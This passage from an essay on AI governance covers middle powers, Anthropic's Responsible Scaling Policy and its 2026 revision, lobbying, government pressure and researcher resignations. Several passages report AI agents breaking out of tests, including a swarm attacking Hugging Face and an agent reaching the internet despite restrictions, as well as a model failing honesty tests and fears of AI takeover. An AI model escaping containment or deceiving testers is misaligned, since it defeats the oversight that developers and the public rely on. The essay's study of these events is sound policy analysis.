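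Liu, writing for the Bennett School at Cambridge, also prefers small coalitions to national self-sufficiency. The components for one kind of advanced optical chip come from French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies, so no country controls the whole supply. Liu argues that countries could bargain better by pooling such strengths. A coalition might also spread the damage from retaliation that would ruin a single member. But the essay outlines a planned research project and gives no example of such a coalition changing a frontier developer's conduct. Leicht's point about defection applies here too, because Washington could offer one member a better deal.

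Tran argues that the United States and China may both need certificates, audits and inspections by someone they trust, because they cannot verify each other's claims about AI and even developers don't fully understand how their models work. Countries with technical skill and ties to both powers could provide these, and would gain influence over the standards by doing so.

The evidence that states without frontier AI shape its rules is weaker than the theory. Tran credits Singapore with a voluntary governance framework, first published in 2019, that industry groups have used as a template. That shows influence over how businesses use AI, but not that a frontier developer changed its safety practices. Tran also says the study covers only three countries, gives too little attention to the EU and does not offer a complete causal theory.

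In Tran's other main example, India used its 2023 G20 presidency to turn discussion away from precaution and security and towards development and inclusion. The AI summits shifted in a similar direction, from Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the first in the series, to France's AI Action Summit in 2025 and India's AI Impact Summit in 2026. If the hosts caused this change, states without a leading developer influenced the agenda by making it focus less on danger. Poorer countries had good reasons to want that, but non-builders won't necessarily press for stricter rules.

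Verification is still the strongest reply to Leicht, because the builders might want it. The nuclear test ban is a precedent. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how to detect underground explosions with seismometers. Swedish scientists led it, and its work became the basis for monitoring the 1996 test ban treaty. Sweden got that role because it had expertise in seismology and belonged to neither military alliance.

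But Swedish expertise was of little use to the nuclear powers until they wanted a test ban. Singaporean inspectors likewise can't create an agreement that the United States and China don't want. September's quarrel over the British institute also suggests that the United States is reluctant to show new models even to a close ally, and Singapore would be asking for access partly on China's behalf. Middle powers could prepare by developing inspection methods and training people, which would cost little and provoke nobody.

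The two sides partly agree. Leicht allows that middle powers might influence AI development again if they first became strong enough, and Chatham House's recommendations are largely about how to become stronger. They differ more over whether middle powers should seek safety rules in the meantime. The Seoul commitments and the British institute suggest that requests can work when builders have to give up little. Leicht is probably right about demands that would require builders to give up a great deal, since no middle power has yet had such a demand met.

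### Would a national laboratory have helped?

France's Mistral is the closest thing Europe has to a national champion in AI. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in Paris in 2023. Its models are good enough to sell widely, but they trail the best American and Chinese ones.

Mistral seems to have made France less willing to regulate. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Mistral had lobbied against strict rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament resisted, and the final Act kept binding duties. The episode supports the suspicion that a government with a developer to protect will ask less of all developers, though France might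 have objected even without Mistral because it wanted an AI industry.

The EU also had to negotiate for five months over Mythos, even though it is home to Mistral. In June, while American restrictions kept Anthropic's models from foreigners, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security offered their own models as alternatives, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Such a substitute makes a country less vulnerable to being cut off, but it doesn't help the country's officials learn what Anthropic's model can do, which they need to know to regulate it.

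A laboratory at the frontier would let its government examine a leading model without anyone else's permission, and rivals would have to take the laboratory's safety practices seriously. In 2026 Leicht estimated that such a project would cost allied democracies about $500 billion between them over four years and need around three million of Nvidia's advanced chips. The United States could block Nvidia from exporting those chips, so a government would need US approval to start a project meant to end its dependence on the United States.

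Britain had a better chance than most states to shape the rules for frontier AI, because DeepMind was a London company until Google bought it in 2014 and still has its headquarters there. The British institute works with DeepMind under a research agreement, but the American parent company decides what to build and when to release it. Hosting the laboratory's researchers has given Britain talent and contacts, but no right to see a model before the public does. Parliament could create that right by law for any developer that sells to British customers, even if Britain never owned a frontier laboratory again.

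## What safety-focused companies have achieved from the frontier

Anthropic has sold AI models since 2023 and competed for the technical lead since 2024, long enough to check some of its claims about the race to the top. Its policies, product launches and lobbying can be dated, and so can its rivals' responses. The dates can't show what those rivals would have done without Anthropic, but other people were often pressing for the same changes, and their efforts give some idea.

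### How the scaling policy spread

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, building on an idea from the evaluation group now called METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. If a model gained a specified dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft before going further. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones mostly undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards they would need. It hoped that rivals would write similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws.

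OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic's claim that both followed its own policy within months is fair for OpenAI. DeepMind took eight months and published four days before the Seoul summit, where governments were about to ask companies for such a document.

OpenAI copied much of the substance. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, and promised not to release any that remained above medium after safeguards and to stop developing any that remained critical. DeepMind's first version was closer to a plan for a policy. It listed dangerous capabilities to watch for and possible protections, but the company would decide later which protections each capability required.

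Both companies had other reasons to act. In July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading American developers. Before its summit that November, the British government asked six companies to publish their safety policies and recommended what it called responsible capability scaling. OpenAI replied in October that it was already working on such a policy. Without Anthropic, some framework would probably have appeared within a year or so, but it might have been vaguer because officials and rivals would have had no working example to point to.

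The RSP's influence is clearest in the text that sixteen companies accepted at Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep it below those thresholds. The RSP has the same basic structure, so Anthropic provided a template for the rule, while Britain and South Korea set the deadline.

Companies have been less reliable about keeping such promises. Google published safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Weaker provisions also spread from one company to another. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its RSP allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause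 to its framework six months later.

Classifiers may be a better example of companies copying the substance of a safety measure. These are separate programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for help with biological weapons. Anthropic developed them to meet its third safety level, which it activated in May 2025, and says that some other companies have since built similar ones. But OpenAI had already put a comparable monitor on two of its models that April, a few months after Anthropic published research on the method, so each company has some claim to have gone first.

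### From company policy to law

Anthropic says the principles behind these voluntary policies informed binding or semi-binding rules in three places: California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice. The link to California's law is the strongest, because the legislature cited the companies' existing practice. The EU's code rests on a law that European governments had been negotiating since 2021, though its drafters could borrow from frameworks that already existed.

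Campaigners and legislators would have demanded something similar anyway. California's earlier attempt, Senate Bill 1047, required developers to write safety protocols and was stricter in other ways. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with the backing of advocacy groups that build no AI. The governor vetoed it that September, and Wiener then introduced Senate Bill 53, which mostly asks companies to publish their plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Companies' voluntary frameworks probably made the second bill easier to pass. They may also have lowered the standard, because lawmakers could require what companies were already doing and avoid a fight over anything more.

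New York's law followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing changes that brought it close to California's and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Anthropic, which had criticised the original, welcomed the amended version.

Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer writes its own framework and can change it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore made the existing practice of having a policy mandatory, but left most of the content to the companies. Anthropic used this freedom less than two months after the law took effect.

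### What Anthropic removed in 2026

The third version of the RSP, released on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to stop training more powerful models if the required safeguards were not ready. Besides competition, Anthropic gave three reasons, one of which was that its tests were ambiguous. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before it finished.

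The company also said that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety. Its third reason was that no company could meet the hardest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

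Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could always meet them. It said this would have betrayed the policy's purpose, and that revising the policy openly was more honest. The new policy separates what Anthropic intends to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. In some circumstances, outside experts will see the report with few or no redactions and review it publicly.

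Anthropic also kept part of its old promise. According to *Time*, it would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that the change showed that risk assessment methods were not keeping up with the models. He liked the emphasis on public reporting, but he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. Losing those thresholds is serious because a threshold written in advance lets outsiders say that a company has broken its word, whereas a risk report mostly lets them disagree with its judgement.

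The revision also matters for the race to the top. Rivals had copied the RSP when doing so required little of them, because no model was near the thresholds that would require a pause. Anthropic, which had originated the commitment to pause, withdrew it once models approached those thresholds. It remained more open than most developers, but it could no longer shame a competitor for refusing to commit to a pause.

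### Models held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the chance to release the first famous chatbot.

No other company followed Anthropic's example in delaying Claude, and none could have, because the delay was private. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but put out ChatGPT, based on an older model, in the meantime. Google had been keeping its own chatbot from the public, largely for fear of embarrassing mistakes, so its restraint and Anthropic's left the market open to OpenAI. Google gave up that caution within weeks of ChatGPT's success and announced a competitor,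 Bard, in February 2023.

The delay may not even have slowed OpenAI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to launch a chatbot within weeks after rumours spread inside the company that Anthropic was developing one. An early Anthropic employee has called Hao an unreliable source, and OpenAI had several reasons to want users quickly. If the account is right, though, Anthropic sped up the release of ChatGPT merely by having a model, even though it was cautious about releasing it.

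In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. It gave access only to about fifty organisations responsible for important software, including its competitors Google and Microsoft. These organisations could use the model to repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

A week later, OpenAI also limited access to a model, offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version adapted for security work, only to vetted users. It had started vetting users for such work in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Still, by spring two leading developers were treating hacking ability as a reason to limit who could use a model, and governments were asking both of them for access.

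Delaying Mythos was useful whether or not other companies did the same. Based on AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, Anthropic could expect several months to pass before anyone could download a similar model. The restricted release gave defenders a head start of about the right length, although the danger it guarded against came from models like Anthropic's own.

### September 2026

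The largest test of Anthropic's influence began on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, when Amodei called for companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. He said AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

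Altman matched the commitment to embedded evaluators the same day. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither announced a similar commitment. So only one of the three rivals whose leaders praised the plan promised to carry out its first step, which is also the easiest of Amodei's three because a company can let in evaluators without slowing its training.

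On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over the agreement. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence was largely public statements from 12 September, when Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for one.

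*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Whatever a court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about setting an example too openly, because a rival that publicly agrees to slow down if others do may look like a member of a cartel. Copying a safeguard independently is still competition.

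OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models later that month, but probably not because of Amodei's essay, since an accident of its own is enough to explain the pause. On 20 September, an agent under test managed to send questions to a public chatbot although it was supposed to have no internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company disclosed this on 25 September and said it would stay paused until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. OpenAI's earlier two-week pause, in late July, also followed an accident of its own, the attack on Hugging Face, and came well before Amodei's essay.

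The second pause was shorter. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), six days after announcing the pause and eleven after the incident. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its announcements could have believed that one of the leading developers was still paused.

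OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A framework like the RSP is meant to produce such decisions. But the next day *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. The company also had strong reasons to be cautious after a summer of public accidents, whatever its framework required.

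On 29 September President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI and the president of OpenAI. Each company would set up internal controls, a dedicated oversight team, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

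Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The comparison has some merit. Seventeen days after his essay, a president who had called fears about AI a hoax that same month asked the industry to accept outside checks, and Meta, which had refused the EU's code, agreed. But an external auditor may only visit and read reports, while an embedded evaluator sees what employees see. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and none of the four steps slows development.

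The clearest sign of Anthropic's influence that month is how quickly outside inspection spread. Leaders of rival companies praised its main request, a slower pace, but the companies agreed on no limit. It is also hard to judge how much Anthropic contributed to the spread of inspection, because the accidents at OpenAI would have increased the pressure for it even if Amodei had written nothing.

### The second essay

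On 30 November, Amodei tried to be more specific by proposing a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to govern the overall pace. He also said that Anthropic would extend its six-week training delay beyond January if its safety work was not ready.

Anthropic used the six-week delay to move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that there was plenty of work to do and that Anthropic had trained its earlier models with most of those issues unfixed.

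Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's own speed. The company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that speed, even a company that stopped all development for six weeks would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 21 months, and Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model.

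In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to develop the next. He calculates that if six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, six such waits would delay the disaster by 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should delay as long as it can, whatever its rivals do. He supports what its advocates call SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

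Amodei presents the wait as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen, and as a first step towards a longer wait that the law would impose on everyone. If the wait helps bring about such a law, its main effect will be on other companies, which Häggström's calculation leaves out. The first RSP shows how this could happen, since rivals and lawmakers adopted a practice that one company had tried. It also shows that they may adopt the form of a practice but drop the part that slows them down.

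### Money and lobbying

A company at the frontier needs enormous amounts of computing power. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, and a month later it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Calvin counts $500 billion in such deals by October 2026. If Anthropic paid that evenly over ten years, it would owe nearly $1 billion a week. A pause in training would not waste all of this computing power, because the same chips can serve customers. But a company with bills of that size can't easily afford to lose those customers by falling behind.

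Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and both develop competing models. Some of the money Anthropic spends on safety work therefore also pays for its rivals' data centres.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Before the sale, according to Karpf, the company was telling investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally put its mission ahead of profit, but investors who paid for a share of that market will expect the company to pursue it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei can't grasp that his moral concerns and self-interest will never align. So far investors have not tested this, and they took the training delay calmly even though the shares had already dipped below their offer price.

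Anthropic's record on California's Senate Bill 1047 is mixed. In July 2024 the company said it could not support the bill as written. It asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to let the attorney general sue only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, rather than for poor precautions alone. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, accepted many of the changes. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

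Legislators rewrote a bill at Anthropic's request, which is unusually direct evidence that a builder has a say. Anthropic used that say to weaken the bill, then gave it lukewarm support that did not prevent a veto. It believed the strict version might have locked in bad rules when nobody knew the right ones. The governor might have vetoed either version. But if Anthropic's later help with Senate Bill 53 counts as a benefit of having a cautious company at the frontier, its part in weakening the earlier bill should count too.

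In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a dangerous model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

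Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who had thought the leaked draft no better than nothing, strongly agreed with both. Amodei may have held these views all along, but Anthropic stated them clearly only after people without a frontier model had publicly attacked its draft. Anthropic was able to put a bill before Congress, but its critics could make it change what it was asking for.

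### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. The same year, it predicted in an investor pitch, which TechCrunch obtained, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. In March 2024 it began to advance the frontier as well as follow it when it released Claude 3, whose largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the benchmarks Anthropic published.

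Rivals matched Anthropic's products at least as fast as its policies. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool after seven weeks and Google after four months. They had taken three and eight months, respectively, to publish their versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies were probably already working on coding agents, and OpenAI was already working on a safety framework, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic prompted the tools or the policies. But if quick imitation counts as evidence of a race to the top on safety, it also counts as evidence of the ordinary race to build more capable AI. Mowshowitz argues more generally that Anthropic is running both races and drawing others into them.

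Coding agents matter especially because AI companies use them to develop AI. The Straits Times reports that METR examined Anthropic from the inside and found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The danger that led Amodei to ask for a slower pace in September came partly from coding agents, a market his company had led.

How much Anthropic has sped up AI development is still uncertain. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 before Anthropic released any product, and ChatGPT's success would have brought Google, Meta and Chinese developers into the race even without Anthropic. Anthropic's effect on the timing of powerful AI before 2024 was probably small, unless the *Atlantic* account is right. Since then it has been one of two or three companies setting the pace, and the others would probably have moved more slowly with one fewer rival.

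DeepMind's founders worried about dangerous AI and asked Google for an ethics board when they sold the company in 2014. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI alone, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they did not trust its direction. Each new company was meant to be more careful than the last, but each added a competitor without removing one. This history counts against the premise that a cautious entrant displaces a reckless one, and it is a reason to put k, the chance that a cautious company stays cautious, well below 1.

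In the earlier formula, i is the share of risk that a company's norms would remove. The evidence for i is good for publishing frameworks, allowing inspection and screening for biological weapons, but weak for anything that makes a rival wait. If most of the danger comes from careless testing, the first three norms could help a lot. If it comes mainly from speed, Anthropic has so far probably added more risk than its example has removed.

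### Limits set in Washington

Building frontier AI has also exposed Anthropic to punishment by the government. The company supplied Claude to the Pentagon and sought assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that might be working for a foreign adversary.

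Within hours, the work went to OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits, though it allowed the military to use the models for any lawful purpose. Dozens of employees at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, which suggests that its refusal impressed people in the industry. Anthropic's refusal did not persuade the Pentagon to accept the restrictions.

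Anthropic has had mixed results in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood as of mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A cautious company is supposed to gain that ability by building frontier models. Four days after the ruling, Amodei signed the accord at the White House, so the government was consulting the company while still punishing it.

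The June withdrawal was quicker and harder to resist. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, so the government had kept them off the market for 19 days, longer than either of OpenAI's voluntary pauses in training.

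OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials had not built a frontier model, and they did not need to persuade either company that caution was good for business.

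## What researchers achieve by leaving, and by staying

OpenAI took over Anthropic's work for the Pentagon within hours, and a large AI company can usually replace one dissenting researcher easily. The researcher can resign and speak out, or stay and argue for changes, and scientists who worked on the first atomic bomb tried both.

### The Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By the end of the year he had learned that the Germans had abandoned the attempt, and he left on Christmas Eve. American security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for family reasons. Historians usually count him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. The remaining scientists tested a bomb seven months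 later, and nothing suggests that his departure slowed them.

Rotblat's influence came later. In 1955 he worked out that an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini the year before had produced far more fallout than officials admitted. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control in private. In 1962 Pugwash participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The American and Soviet governments took up the idea but couldn't agree on inspections, so the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

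Rotblat did not publish a full account of why he left the Manhattan Project until 1985, so the fame of his resignation can't have helped Pugwash much. Pugwash depended more on his expertise and contacts, and on participants who still advised their governments.

Leo Szilard, who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Germany, stayed at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory and protested there. Franck had taken his post on condition that he could present his views on using the bomb to someone at the top of government. In June 1945 a committee he chaired urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first, warning that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington. Four scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, then told the government that they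 could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, 70 Chicago scientists signed Szilard's petition to President Truman, but it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The protesters did better after the war. In late 1945 they and other project scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. The law Truman signed in August 1946 instead put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists had powerful allies in Congress and the White House, but legislators also wanted to hear from people who had built the bomb. The protesters had helped make the weapons that destroyed two cities, while Rotblat had contributed only in the months before he left. Still, staying until the end did not ruin their standing as critics, and Szilard attended the first Pugwash conference alongside Rotblat.

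### What followed earlier departures from AI companies

Some researchers have left AI companies over safety and founded new ones. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, recalls that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. People who do this can keep a builder's influence, but they are still building AI and have only refused to work for one company.

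Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Also in May 2023, Time reported, Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, which shows that people could say that much without resigning. Resigning probably mattered more in 2024, when Hinton publicly supported California's Senate Bill 1047, which Google opposed.

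Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team within days. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to do similar work. Resigning moved his own efforts to a company he trusted more, but it didn't get his old team more resources.

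Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast the future of AI for OpenAI, got the company to change a rule for departing staff. He said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that he resigned in April 2024 partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. In May, the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in *Vox*. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and within a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo also kept his shares.

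Piper's documents were a large part of why OpenAI dropped the exit terms, and the departures of Leike and Sutskever had already drawn reporters to the company. Kokotajlo's case also had advantages that most warnings about AI lack. Anyone could check the terms, few people were willing to defend them, and OpenAI could drop them without slowing its research.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking all advanced AI companies to give up such agreements. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, The Hill reported. California's Senate Bill 53 later gave some employees of large developers legal protection when they report catastrophic risks.

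### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was much less senior than Hinton or Leike. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In seven posts on X on 8 September 2026, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were locked in a race. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers who chose their words to sound sensible in the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

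Forlini complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do, but Coxon had made at least one suggestion. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes a post saying that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Nolan reported that Coxon also urged researchers at AI companies to use the moment to demand different conditions, rather than put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". They could put this pressure on their employers without resigning.

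Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, and employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but strict rules on AI would probably make them worth less. Under the terms that Kokotajlo exposed, criticising OpenAI could have cost Coxon those shares, so Kokotajlo's resignation may have made Coxon's easier.

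Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This was a prediction rather than a report of misconduct, so a regulator can't investigate it, and a company can agree with it without changing what it does.

According to paddo, his first post had 169 million views by 13 September. By Lichtenberg's figures, Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", had drawn about 1 million.

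Coxon's message was hardly new, and Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing. When Hinton resigned, data centres were not yet a political issue, but by September 2026 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64 percent of respondents thought it was not good to build them rapidly, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. Coxon had also arranged press coverage in advance, and paddo notes that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post.

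Lichtenberg warns against treating the size of the audience as evidence that Coxon was right. People often believe a claim because they keep seeing it and because others seem to believe it, and this can spread false warnings as easily as true ones.

### The response in Congress

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee to study it. The reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’*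 (2026).

Some legislators were unmoved. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

By mid-September, Congress had almost lost its chance to pass anything before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. House leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the elections. By the end of September, talks between the parties in the Senate had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

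Two senators tried to advance bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately unless a senator objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried in mid-September with his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried with a different bill on 29 September. Republicans blocked both, Lau and colleagues report.

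Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier AI developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

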